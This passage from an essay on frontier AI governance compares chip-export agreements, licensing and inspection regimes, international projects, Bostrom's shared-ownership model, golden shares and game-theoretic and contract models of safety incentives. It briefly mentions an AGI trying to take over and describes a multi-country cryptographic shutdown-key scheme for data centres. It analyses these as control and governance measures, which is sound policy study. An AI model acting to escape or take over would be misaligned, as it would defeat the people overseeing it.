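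Belfield discusses the objections that the agreement would encourage smuggling, that it would divide the world into countries that may have advanced chips and countries that may not, and that it could antagonise China. He replies that existing US export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer a way back to the market. He also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be fairly small. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in China shows that this no longer holds there.

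The threat would also do little to restrain the United States. Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but this is hard to imagine. The chip agreement would give the agency real power over importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which do far less frontier training. The agency would have to rely on the consent of the countries where most of that training takes place.

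### Red lines before a new laboratory

Belfield proposes that the allies build both an inspection agency and a joint project. The post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects that combination, at least for now. The post and its author's reply below it distinguish three ideas that go by the name "CERN for AI". The first, merging all the leading companies and pausing development, would help safety, but hardly anyone openly campaigns for it. The second, a new laboratory, is the version politicians prefer, but without a pause it would remain two or three generations behind and probably do little for safety. The third, a research centre with no power of enforcement, would not change the companies' incentives.

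The author wants first an international treaty on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then an agency like the IAEA to verify it. The argument assumes that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. It also assumes that catastrophic risks may be only months or years away, so stopping the worst developments takes priority over building anything new. The author accepts that people who reject these assumptions may reach different conclusions.

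Both are open to challenge. A red line needs a test that shows when somebody has crossed it, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard such tests can be to interpret even with deep access, so enforcement might have to wait for more research. The short deadline is a problem for a treaty as well as for a laboratory. In a report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic said that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build" and that the world doesn't have that long this time.

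The post supports its proposed order with precedents. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold, and the AI Office came afterwards. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer before they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, whose limits they then tightened gradually. The post also cites the NPT and the IAEA, but in that case the agency came before the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates the IAEA's statute to 1956 and the NPT to 1970. The agency started with limited powers, more than a decade before governments agreed on the treaty it now polices. Belfield's gradual plan is closer to that history than the post's proposal is.

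The author would gladly support a merger of the companies combined with a pause if someone proposed a credible version. The disagreement with the designers of MAGIC is therefore mostly about what is politically possible, which is hard to settle from precedents. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was the most feasible, but identified policies that would be useful under all three.

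### What governments and companies have endorsed

Since the summer of 2026, governments and companies have endorsed many parts of a licensing regime, but seldom in binding form. On 21 September, the president of the European Commission joined leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. Such an institution would be quite close to Belfield's agency, but the signatories agreed only to explore the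 idea.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not sign.

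The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. But another passage calls for developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text gives no international body a right to enter a data centre.

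In the United States, California already has a binding law, SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. At the federal level, the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment in October. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* goes further, calling for a national framework based on the state laws and a stronger federal centre for evaluating models.

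By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to licensing because developers would need approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time if its supporters are right about the speed of AI progress.

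| Measure | Binding in December 2026? | Provision for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No | Independent evaluation, and a proposal to explore an international body for verification |
| Paris Declaration | No | Independent evaluation under national oversight, with no international inspectors |
| Amodei's proposal | No | Mandatory tests by an agency or authorised private firms |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Government bodies can verify companies' claims |
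| FRONTIER Act | No, proposed | Federal evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | No, proposed | Federal evaluations, with approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | No, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

### Whether the race would go on

Advocates of international ownership reply that developers would continue to race under inspection. A licence sets minimum requirements, but each developer still gains by building the next model first. The advocates expect developers to meet the requirements with as little effort as possible and put their remaining resources into speed.

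But a licensing authority can slow everyone down at once. If every licence requires three more months of testing, no laboratory falls behind by doing the tests. Coordinating a slowdown between countries is harder, because a government that slows its own companies needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. In the report quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic favours a verified slowdown but warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also thinks the incentive to cheat is enormous, because a developer that carries on while the others pause could take the lead.

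How much inspection can help depends on how much a cheat would gain. Suppose two countries can each hold back or race. Let R be the value to a country if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race and S if it holds back alone, and suppose that P is greater than S. If T is greater than R, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors cannot solve it unless someone also punishes the cheats they catch. But racing alone might be worse than mutual restraint, for example because the winner could lose control of what it had built. R is then greater than T, and a country races only because it fears that the other will. It should hold back if its confidence *p* that the other country will do so satisfies

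p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

Suppose a country's payoff is 4 if both countries show restraint (R), 3 if it alone cheats (T), 2 if both cheat (P) and 0 if only the other cheats (S). Restraint is then its better choice only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other country will also show restraint. Inspectors could provide that confidence. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That claim is easiest to defend if R is greater than T, but Anthropic's warning about the incentive to cheat suggests that some developers may think T is greater.

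The same calculation applies to an exclusive project, because its members could still train models in secret and other states might never join. But such a project could make cheating less attractive, because a member that broke away would risk losing its share of a valuable common project. If that reduced T from 3 to 2 in the example, each country would need to be only a little more than 50% sure that the other would not cheat.

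## The case for shared stakes in private developers

Countries could also share in the gains from frontier AI by buying stock in the companies that already lead the field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, makes the fullest case for this approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He describes his model as basically the status quo, which he thinks could move closer to the ideal. He isn't strongly convinced of the view, but he wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

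### How open global investment would work

Under open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, and investors from almost anywhere can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but his main example has one, "AGI Corp", based in the United States and listed on a stock exchange. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

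AGI Corp might issue shares with one vote, ten votes or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and some of the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the United States could offer the right to buy these shares to countries that helped it restrict chip exports. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show that shareholders' votes can be far out of proportion to their share of the profits. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the stock and one-vote shares the rest, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

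The host government would keep most of its power over safety. It could vet AGI Corp's technical staff, forbid the company to release a product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. It could also help AGI Corp gain a long lead by subsidising it, letting it buy up competitors and denying them advanced chips. Shared ownership can therefore produce the monopoly that advocates of international ownership want, which would make it possible to pause development.

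Other governments could vote as shareholders and regulate what AGI Corp sold on their territory. If it were a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, governments could seize AGI Corp data centres on their soil.

### Comparison with a national or international project

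Bostrom compares his model with a national project like the wartime Manhattan Project and with international ones like CERN and Intelsat. He argues first that his model would include more people than a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would leave out the other 95.8%. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people hold equal stakes and the rest hold nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so than under the national project.

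The same method doesn't favour shares over a joint project. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" have about 9% of the world's population, so equal stakes for all their citizens would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.91. The comparison also covers only stock ownership, and voting power could be far more concentrated.

Bostrom's argument about incentives is stronger. Founders and investors would keep most of what they have, so they would have less reason to fight the plan than to fight nationalisation. Influential shareholders in many countries would want to protect the company from seizure. For the same reason, multinationals that build in countries with uncertain rule of law sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors.

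A stake could also make a rival state less desperate to win. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, each had to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. If shares in the winner's company raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, each would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. The shareholder needs no say over safety for this to work, but it must trust the host to let the profits be paid out. The host might also refuse to export its most capable systems, which would leave foreign shareholders richer but their countries militarily weaker. Bostrom accepts that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though they might reduce the projects' urgency or scale.

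His model would also be quick to set up, since it needs no treaty and private investors could provide the money. He doubts that an international project could move as fast as a company, or keep secrets with staff from all over the world. But he concedes that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because an American company would pay most of its tax to the United States.

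Bostrom also thinks that American property law would protect foreign partners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but in 1946 Congress cut the British off. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

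Compensation protects a shareholder's money much better than it protects their say in the company. One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty shows this. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A government that had bought shares in AGI Corp to influence its safety decisions could similarly lose that influence and be offered only money in return.

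### What a share gives its holder

A share can carry several rights, and a company or its host government can grant some without the others.

| Right | What it allows | What a foreign minority shareholder could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Receiving dividends and selling at a profit | The same payment per share as other holders of that class, before any tax on foreign investors |
| Votes | Helping to decide shareholder matters | Too few to win alone, and the host may restrict them |
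| Board seats | Helping to choose managers and set strategy | None without the support of other shareholders or a special agreement |
| Information | Seeing accounts or, with special access, technical evidence | Published accounts, while the host may bar access to sensitive technology |
| Veto | Blocking particular decisions | None unless the company grants one and the host allows it |

OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies when Bostrom wrote his paper. Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Some of the buyers were also its suppliers. Google paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock.

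Anthropic's listing offered investors a share of its profits but little control over the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. Those shares carry one vote each. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. A foreign government that bought every share on sale would still lose any general shareholder vote in which the founders opposed it.

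The American government can restrict foreign shareholders further. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreigner from buying a controlling interest, and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on the condition that the buyer accepts fewer votes or less information. Bostrom mentions these powers when he discusses how the government controls arms manufacturers, and the government would probably want at least as much control over AGI. Such restrictions would leave a foreign shareholder with little except income.

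Owning shares is also a poor way to learn about safety. METR's evaluators got access by agreement with Anthropic and saw far more of its evidence on risk than an ordinary shareholder would.

The strongest power Bostrom would consider giving foreign governments doesn't depend on shares. Each of *M* countries could hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to AGI Corp's data centres, which would run only while messages from at least *N* countries kept arriving. Any *M* − *N* + 1 countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages. With nine countries and *N* set at four, that would take six. Bostrom proposes this to deter the host from seizing the company, but countries could also use the keys to stop a dangerous training run.

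### Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions, however small the holder's stake. Governments have used such shares to keep some control over privately owned companies. Bostrom mentions them only in a footnote, where he says that a government's golden share can amount to "soft nationalization" and would take his model further from its ideal.

The US government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025. It was one of the concessions the Japanese company Nippon Steel made to win approval for its $14.1 billion takeover, completed in June. The share gives the administration a say in certain decisions, including whether to close or idle plants.

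In September, U.S. Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that President Trump used the golden share to block the plan, but accounts differ on whether he formally used it. According to a newspaper report cited in *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant*, the commerce secretary told the company's chief executive that Trump was invoking the share. A White House statement quoted by TTNews mentions only the threat of invoking it. U.S. Steel reversed its decision and said it would continue to supply the plant with slabs.

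The veto worked within weeks and without majority ownership. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over starting a large training run or releasing a model. But someone would have to list those decisions in advance, so the share, like any incomplete contract, would not cover decisions that nobody foresaw. A government also might not learn of an internal training run in time to veto it, whereas the closure of a steel plant is hard to hide.

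A golden share in an AI company might add little to the US government's power, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026 without owning any of its stock. A foreign government would gain much more from a golden share. If several states jointly held a veto over frontier training, they would have part of what international ownership offers while private investors paid for the chips. But the host country would have to allow it, and recent American proposals would give stakes only to the United States.

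Those proposals differ mainly in how much control they would give. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake would bring in money but few votes. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced to take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, including chip makers, and distribute annual payments to all Americans. Sanders also wants enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, according to *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).

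### Objections and replies

Bostrom's paper drew many objections on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the risk of human extinction. Dai objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise huge gains for founders and early investors who had increased that risk. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who had followed the existing rules. He suggested that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Such a tax would reduce the founders' wealth but not their voting power. Another commenter wanted to dilute the existing owners' shares massively, which would reduce their voting power too.

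Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders. But he argues that they would probably have even less under a purely American project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

Selling shares can also speed up the race, because a developer can spend the proceeds on more compute. One commenter suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the open market, so that their money would go to the previous owners. That would help, but the company in Bostrom's main example might still sell new shares to the public, as Anthropic did. Another commenter argued that the only safe choice was not to build AGI. Bostrom answered that his paper compares ways of developing AGI and doesn't consider whether to develop it. He agreed that his model would presumably be wrong for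 anyone who wanted to stop development completely, but he thinks people are more likely to succeed in aligning AI than in shutting it down.

Owning shares may also change what the owner wants. A commenter warned that investors in a leading laboratory lose money if they support regulation that lowers its value. Governments would too: a state with 10% of a $1 trillion company would lose $30 billion if a long pause cut the share price by 30%. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that a government shareholder could protect incumbents.

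### Who would decide about safety

Other commenters worried that a company's leaders could use AGI for their own ends, or that the AGI itself could try to take over. Bostrom replied that government projects face the same dangers, and that his proposal has two safeguards where a Manhattan Project has one, because both the company and the host government would have to approve a risky AI model. However, foreign shareholders would hold neither veto. If there are several companies, each can veto only its own models, and Bostrom accepts that one company may build what another refuses to build.

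He also expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary regulation. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders must use judgement because nobody can write rules for every event. To keep up, the government might place officials inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. The important decisions would then fall to company executives and officials of the host state, much as they do now.

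Wider share ownership would mostly change who gets paid. Where it did affect safety decisions, it might weaken the host government's power over developers. Bostrom wants influential shareholders to resist nationalisation and punitive taxes, but a long halt to training could cost them just as much, so they would have the same reason to resist it. Foreign governments would get a real say only through something like a golden share or shutdown keys, and the host would have to agree to either.

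## The incomplete-contracts model of owning and regulating

A licence, a shareholders' agreement and the charter of a joint project would all leave some safety decisions open. In their 1997 paper on prisons, Hart and colleagues modelled mathematically how a private owner and a government would each make the decisions that a contract leaves open. Most of the model carries over to AI, and with a small extension it can be used to compare ownership with inspection.

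### The manager, the government and the contract

A government and a manager sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager then looks for improvements that the contract doesn't mention. She can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality, at a loss worth b(e). She can also put effort *i* into raising quality, which brings a gain of β(i) after subtracting any extra running costs. Both sides then see what she has found and can renegotiate.

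The contract is too vague to rule out either kind of improvement, so the facility's owner decides whether to adopt it. A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without asking anyone, while a manager employed by the government needs the government's approval.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Effort spent on cutting costs | Work on training and releasing a model sooner or more cheaply |
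| c(e) | The saving | Money and time saved, for example by shortening a round of tests |
| b(e) | Harm that the contract does not forbid | Expected damage from dangers that the shorter tests miss |
| *i* | Effort spent on raising quality | Work on making a model safer or more useful than the rules require |
| β(i) | The gain in quality, net of running costs | The value of, say, a better way to detect deception by a model |
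| λ | The share of the gains that needs this manager | The share that a project would lose if its research team left |

In the AI version, the facility is the data centre and whatever else the training run needs. The government is a licensing authority or, under international ownership, the member states acting jointly.

The last symbol, λ, matters only under public ownership. When a manager employed by the government finds an improvement, part of the idea becomes known inside the organisation, and the government could use that part even if it replaced her. The remaining share, λ, is lost without her. A λ of 1 means that nobody can replace her.

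For a leading AI laboratory, λ may be quite high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) points out that California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so researchers there can take their knowledge to a rival. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. But a method that the team has already written down and built into its software would survive their departure, which lowers λ.

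Licensing fits the model less well than ownership does. In the model, the government pays for the service, so a private manager who finds a way to raise quality can ask for more money. A licensing authority doesn't usually buy anything from the developers it licenses. Hart and colleagues don't work through the case of regulation.

### What each owner would choose

Someone who cared about everybody's gains and losses equally would choose *e* and *i* to maximise

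c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

where effort costs one unit of money per unit. A private owner leaves out the harm, because the government bears it. She keeps the whole saving. But she has no reason to raise quality for nothing, so she bargains with the government over the gain, and the model assumes that they split it evenly. Leaving aside the fixed price and basic costs, her payoff is

c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

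Under public ownership, the government could get a share 1 − λ of the net gains without the manager. The two sides bargain only over the remaining λ, and she receives half of it:

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Each decision-maker puts in effort until one more unit would bring in only what it costs. If c′ is the extra saving from a small amount of extra effort, and b′ and β′ have similar meanings, the conditions are:

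| Decision-maker | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Manager under public ownership | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into raising quality. The government's employee puts too little into both, and she tries as hard as a private owner to raise quality only if she is irreplaceable. A private developer would therefore be too keen to find ways of shortening its tests. The staff of an international project would have little reason to shorten them, but also less reason than a private developer to come up with better methods.

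In this model, private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little scope for cutting costs and the government's employees are replaceable. Public ownership is better when the harm from cost-cutting nearly cancels out the saving and either quality improvements don't matter much or the manager is almost irreplaceable. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

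A product's danger does not by itself determine whether the government should own its producer. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for designing and making weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters a great deal. They would keep the armed forces public, because a government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him immediately. If it had hired a private army, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

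AI development resembles both cases. A licence can require a model to pass a particular test, much as a contract can require a missile to hit its target. It is much harder to specify how carefully a developer should look for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### A worked example

Suppose c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = θc(e) and β(i) = 4√i. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The number θ is the harm done per unit of money saved. All the figures are invented, and nobody knows the value of θ for AI training.

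The private owner's condition c′ = 1 becomes 2/√e = 1, so *e* is 4. She saves 8 and does harm of 8θ. Her condition for quality becomes 1/√i = 1, so *i* is 1 and the gain in quality is 4. After subtracting 5 for effort, the total surplus, meaning everyone's gains minus everyone's losses, is

8 − 8θ + 4 − 5 = 7 − 8θ

Under public ownership, √e is λ(1 − θ) and √i is λ, as long as θ is no more than 1. The total surplus is then

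(4λ − λ²)[1 + (1 − θ)²]

The table compares the two when λ is 0.5.

| Harm per unit saved | Decision-maker | Saving | Harm | Gain in quality | Cost of effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | Ideal | 6.40 | 1.28 | 8 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| θ = 0.2 | Private owner | 8.00 | 1.60 | 4 | 5.00 | 5.40 |
| θ = 0.2 | Public owner | 1.60 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.41 | 2.87 |
| θ = 0.8 | Ideal | 1.60 | 1.28 | 8 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
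| θ = 0.8 | Private owner | 8.00 | 6.40 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| θ = 0.8 | Public owner | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.82 |

When θ is 0.2, the private owner cuts costs a little too much, but the public owner forgoes most of the worthwhile savings. Quality, counting both the harm and the gain, is also higher under private ownership, at 2.4 compared with 1.68. When θ is 0.8, the private owner behaves the same way, because she ignores the harm. Her cuts now do nearly as much harm as they save, and quality falls to −2.4, while the publicly employed manager hardly cuts costs at all.

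Public ownership becomes better than private ownership once θ reaches about 0.63, or only a third if the manager is irreplaceable. Hart's coal mine, by contrast, was hardly worth buying if its manager was irreplaceable. She can demand a lot of money in both cases, but in the prison model the prospect of that money makes her work harder, and the government can still refuse a harmful cut. A project that depended completely on its research team could therefore be expensive for its members and still do more good than one with replaceable staff.

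The example differs from the paper in one respect, the shape of b. Hart and colleagues assume that b is convex, so each further step in cutting costs does at least as much harm as the last. In the example, harm is a fixed fraction of the saving, which simplifies the arithmetic but makes b flatten out as effort increases. If harm instead rose in proportion to effort, and the private owner still did harm of 8θ in total, the switch would come when θ is about 0.5. The shape of b therefore affects where the switch comes, but the trade-off is the same.

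### Adding inspection

Hart and colleagues did not model inspection, so the following extension is an illustration and not one of their results. Suppose that inspectors can prove some of the harm and that the government fines the private owner for it. She then bears a share φ of the harm, and her condition for cutting costs becomes

c′ − φb′ = 1

With no inspection, φ is 0 and she ignores the harm as before. If φ is 1, she makes the ideal choice about cutting costs. The value of φ depends on how much of the harm the inspectors can prove and on the size of the fine. It is 0.5 if they can prove half of the harm and the fine equals the harm they prove, or if they can prove only a quarter but the fine is twice the harm they prove. The government receives whatever the owner pays, so fines cancel out in the total surplus, but the cost of the inspectors reduces it.

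In the example, √e becomes 2(1 − φθ). When θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, the owner's effort on cutting costs falls from 4 to 1.44. She saves 4.8, causes harm of 3.84, and still improves quality by 4 with one unit of effort. The total surplus is 2.52 before the cost of the inspectors.

| Arrangement | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6.56 | 4.16 | 4.00 |
| Private owner, no inspection | 5.40 | 0.60 | −9.00 |
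| Private owner, φ = 0.5 | 5.52 | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| Public owner, λ = 0.5 | 2.87 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| Public owner, λ = 1 | 4.92 | 3.12 | 3.00 |

When cost-cutting does little harm, inspection adds only 0.12 and is probably not worth paying for. When θ is 0.8, it adds 1.92. A private owner under inspection then does better than a public owner with a λ of 0.5, as long as the inspectors cost less than 0.70. If the inspectors cost nothing, they would only need to make the private owner bear about 28% of the harm to match that public owner.

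A public project with an irreplaceable team is harder to outperform. It produces 3.12 when θ is 0.8, and a private owner would have to bear at least 87.5% of the harm to match it. φ would get that high only if inspectors were very good or fines were very large.

Inspection costs money under either international or private ownership. An exclusive international project would have to pay inspectors to look for hidden data centres, while an authority licensing private developers would need people who could tell whether a developer had tested its model properly. Which costs more depends on how easily data centres and careless tests can be hidden.

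### When the harm exceeds the saving

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. They leave out the opposite case, which they say is easy to analyse. That case is probably the most important one for AI, since cutting testing by a few weeks could save a developer some money but let through a danger that does far greater harm to other people.

Suppose θ is 2, so each unit saved does two units of harm. A private owner without inspection still puts four units of effort into cutting costs. She saves 8 units and does 16 units of harm, and the total surplus is −9. A public owner would turn down every such saving, so the manager wouldn't look for any. With a λ of 0.5, the surplus is 1.75, all of it from better quality. A private owner with a φ of 0.5 also gives up on harmful savings, because the fines would cancel them out. She has a stronger incentive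 to raise quality than the replaceable public manager, so the surplus is higher, at 3.

The figure of −9 assumes that the government and the private owner do not strike a deal. In his Nobel lecture, Hart says that they should renegotiate when the loss of quality is worth more than the saving, since the government would rather pay the owner to drop the idea. But the prospect of payment gives her a reason to think of more harmful ideas. With the paper's even split, she would put in nine units of effort and find savings of 12 that would do 24 in harm. The government would pay her 18 to drop them. This would prevent the harm, but her nine units of effort would be wasted, and the surplus would be −6.

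In theory, the government could recover such payments by charging the owner in advance for the right to run the facility. Hart and colleagues discuss the example of a country that hires a contractor to conduct its foreign policy. The contractor could demand money every time the policy changed, and might be too poor to pay enough in advance for that right. AI developers already have their data centres and have not paid any government in advance for the right to receive such payments.

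Inspection has an advantage when harm is very large compared with the saving. The owner drops a harmful saving once φθ reaches 1, so if the harm is 100 times the saving, she needs to bear only 1% of the harm. Small fines or a small chance of being caught could then be enough to deter her. But companies are least able to pay for the biggest harms.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

The model assumes that nobody runs out of money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what happens when a firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose that an accident would do damage *L*, and that spending *x* on care reduces its probability to p(x). Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets of only *y* can't lose more than *y*. If it cares only about its expected costs and is always liable for its accidents, it minimises x + p(x)y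 instead. The two conditions are

−p′(x)L = 1 for society, and −p′(x)y = 1 for the firm

The firm takes as much care as it would if the accident could do damage of only *y*. In terms of the inspection example, φ can be no higher than *y*/*L* when the firm pays only after an accident, even if everyone knows who caused it. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million, which might build a nuclear power plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it stands to lose only its assets.

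Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked in 2025 whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft certainly could, but that many start-ups might go bankrupt. He wasn't sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, and put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion.

Both companies have since become far richer. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, values each at about $1.2 trillion and puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion. A $20 billion bill would hurt either company but probably wouldn't ruin it.

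A catastrophe could cost much more than that. If it did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.2 trillion would bear at most 12% of it, and probably less, because the company's shares would collapse after such an accident. With a φ of 0.12, the private owner in the example produces a surplus of 1.18 when θ is 0.8, which is less than the public owner's 1.82. When θ is 2, she produces a surplus of −5.4. She would still have some reason to cut costs in ways that did up to eight times as much harm as they saved. For a company worth $10 billion, φ would be 0.001, and the owner would have some reason to make cuts that did up to 1,000 times as much harm as they saved.

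Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its IPO filing. It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and warns that losses from a catastrophe could be more than insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to collect damages, so φ would be zero.

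Public ownership doesn't have this weakness in the model, because it works through the government's power to refuse a cost saving that would cause harm. The government has to care about the damage, but it doesn't need to be able to pay for it.

Under inspection, a regulator can also partly avoid the problem by fining companies for risk before any harm occurs. If a careless test raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1.2 trillion can pay a $10 billion fine, but not $10 trillion. However, someone has to estimate the increase in risk, and a company facing such a large fine would contest the evidence.

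Shavell finds that negligence rules give firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which a firm pays for every accident it causes. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, so even a firm that couldn't pay for all the damage may choose to take it. A negligence rule would suit AI well if courts could determine what proper care was. In Hart and colleagues' model, courts can't do this because nobody can prove how much effort the manager put into cutting costs. For the rule to work, inspectors would have to turn at least some of what they saw into evidence a court could use.

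Compulsory insurance is another way of charging for risk in advance, because the premium reflects the expected damage. It works well only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell warns that otherwise an insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one that risks losing its own assets. What insurers can pay is also limited. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, roughly a ninth of the damage in the example.

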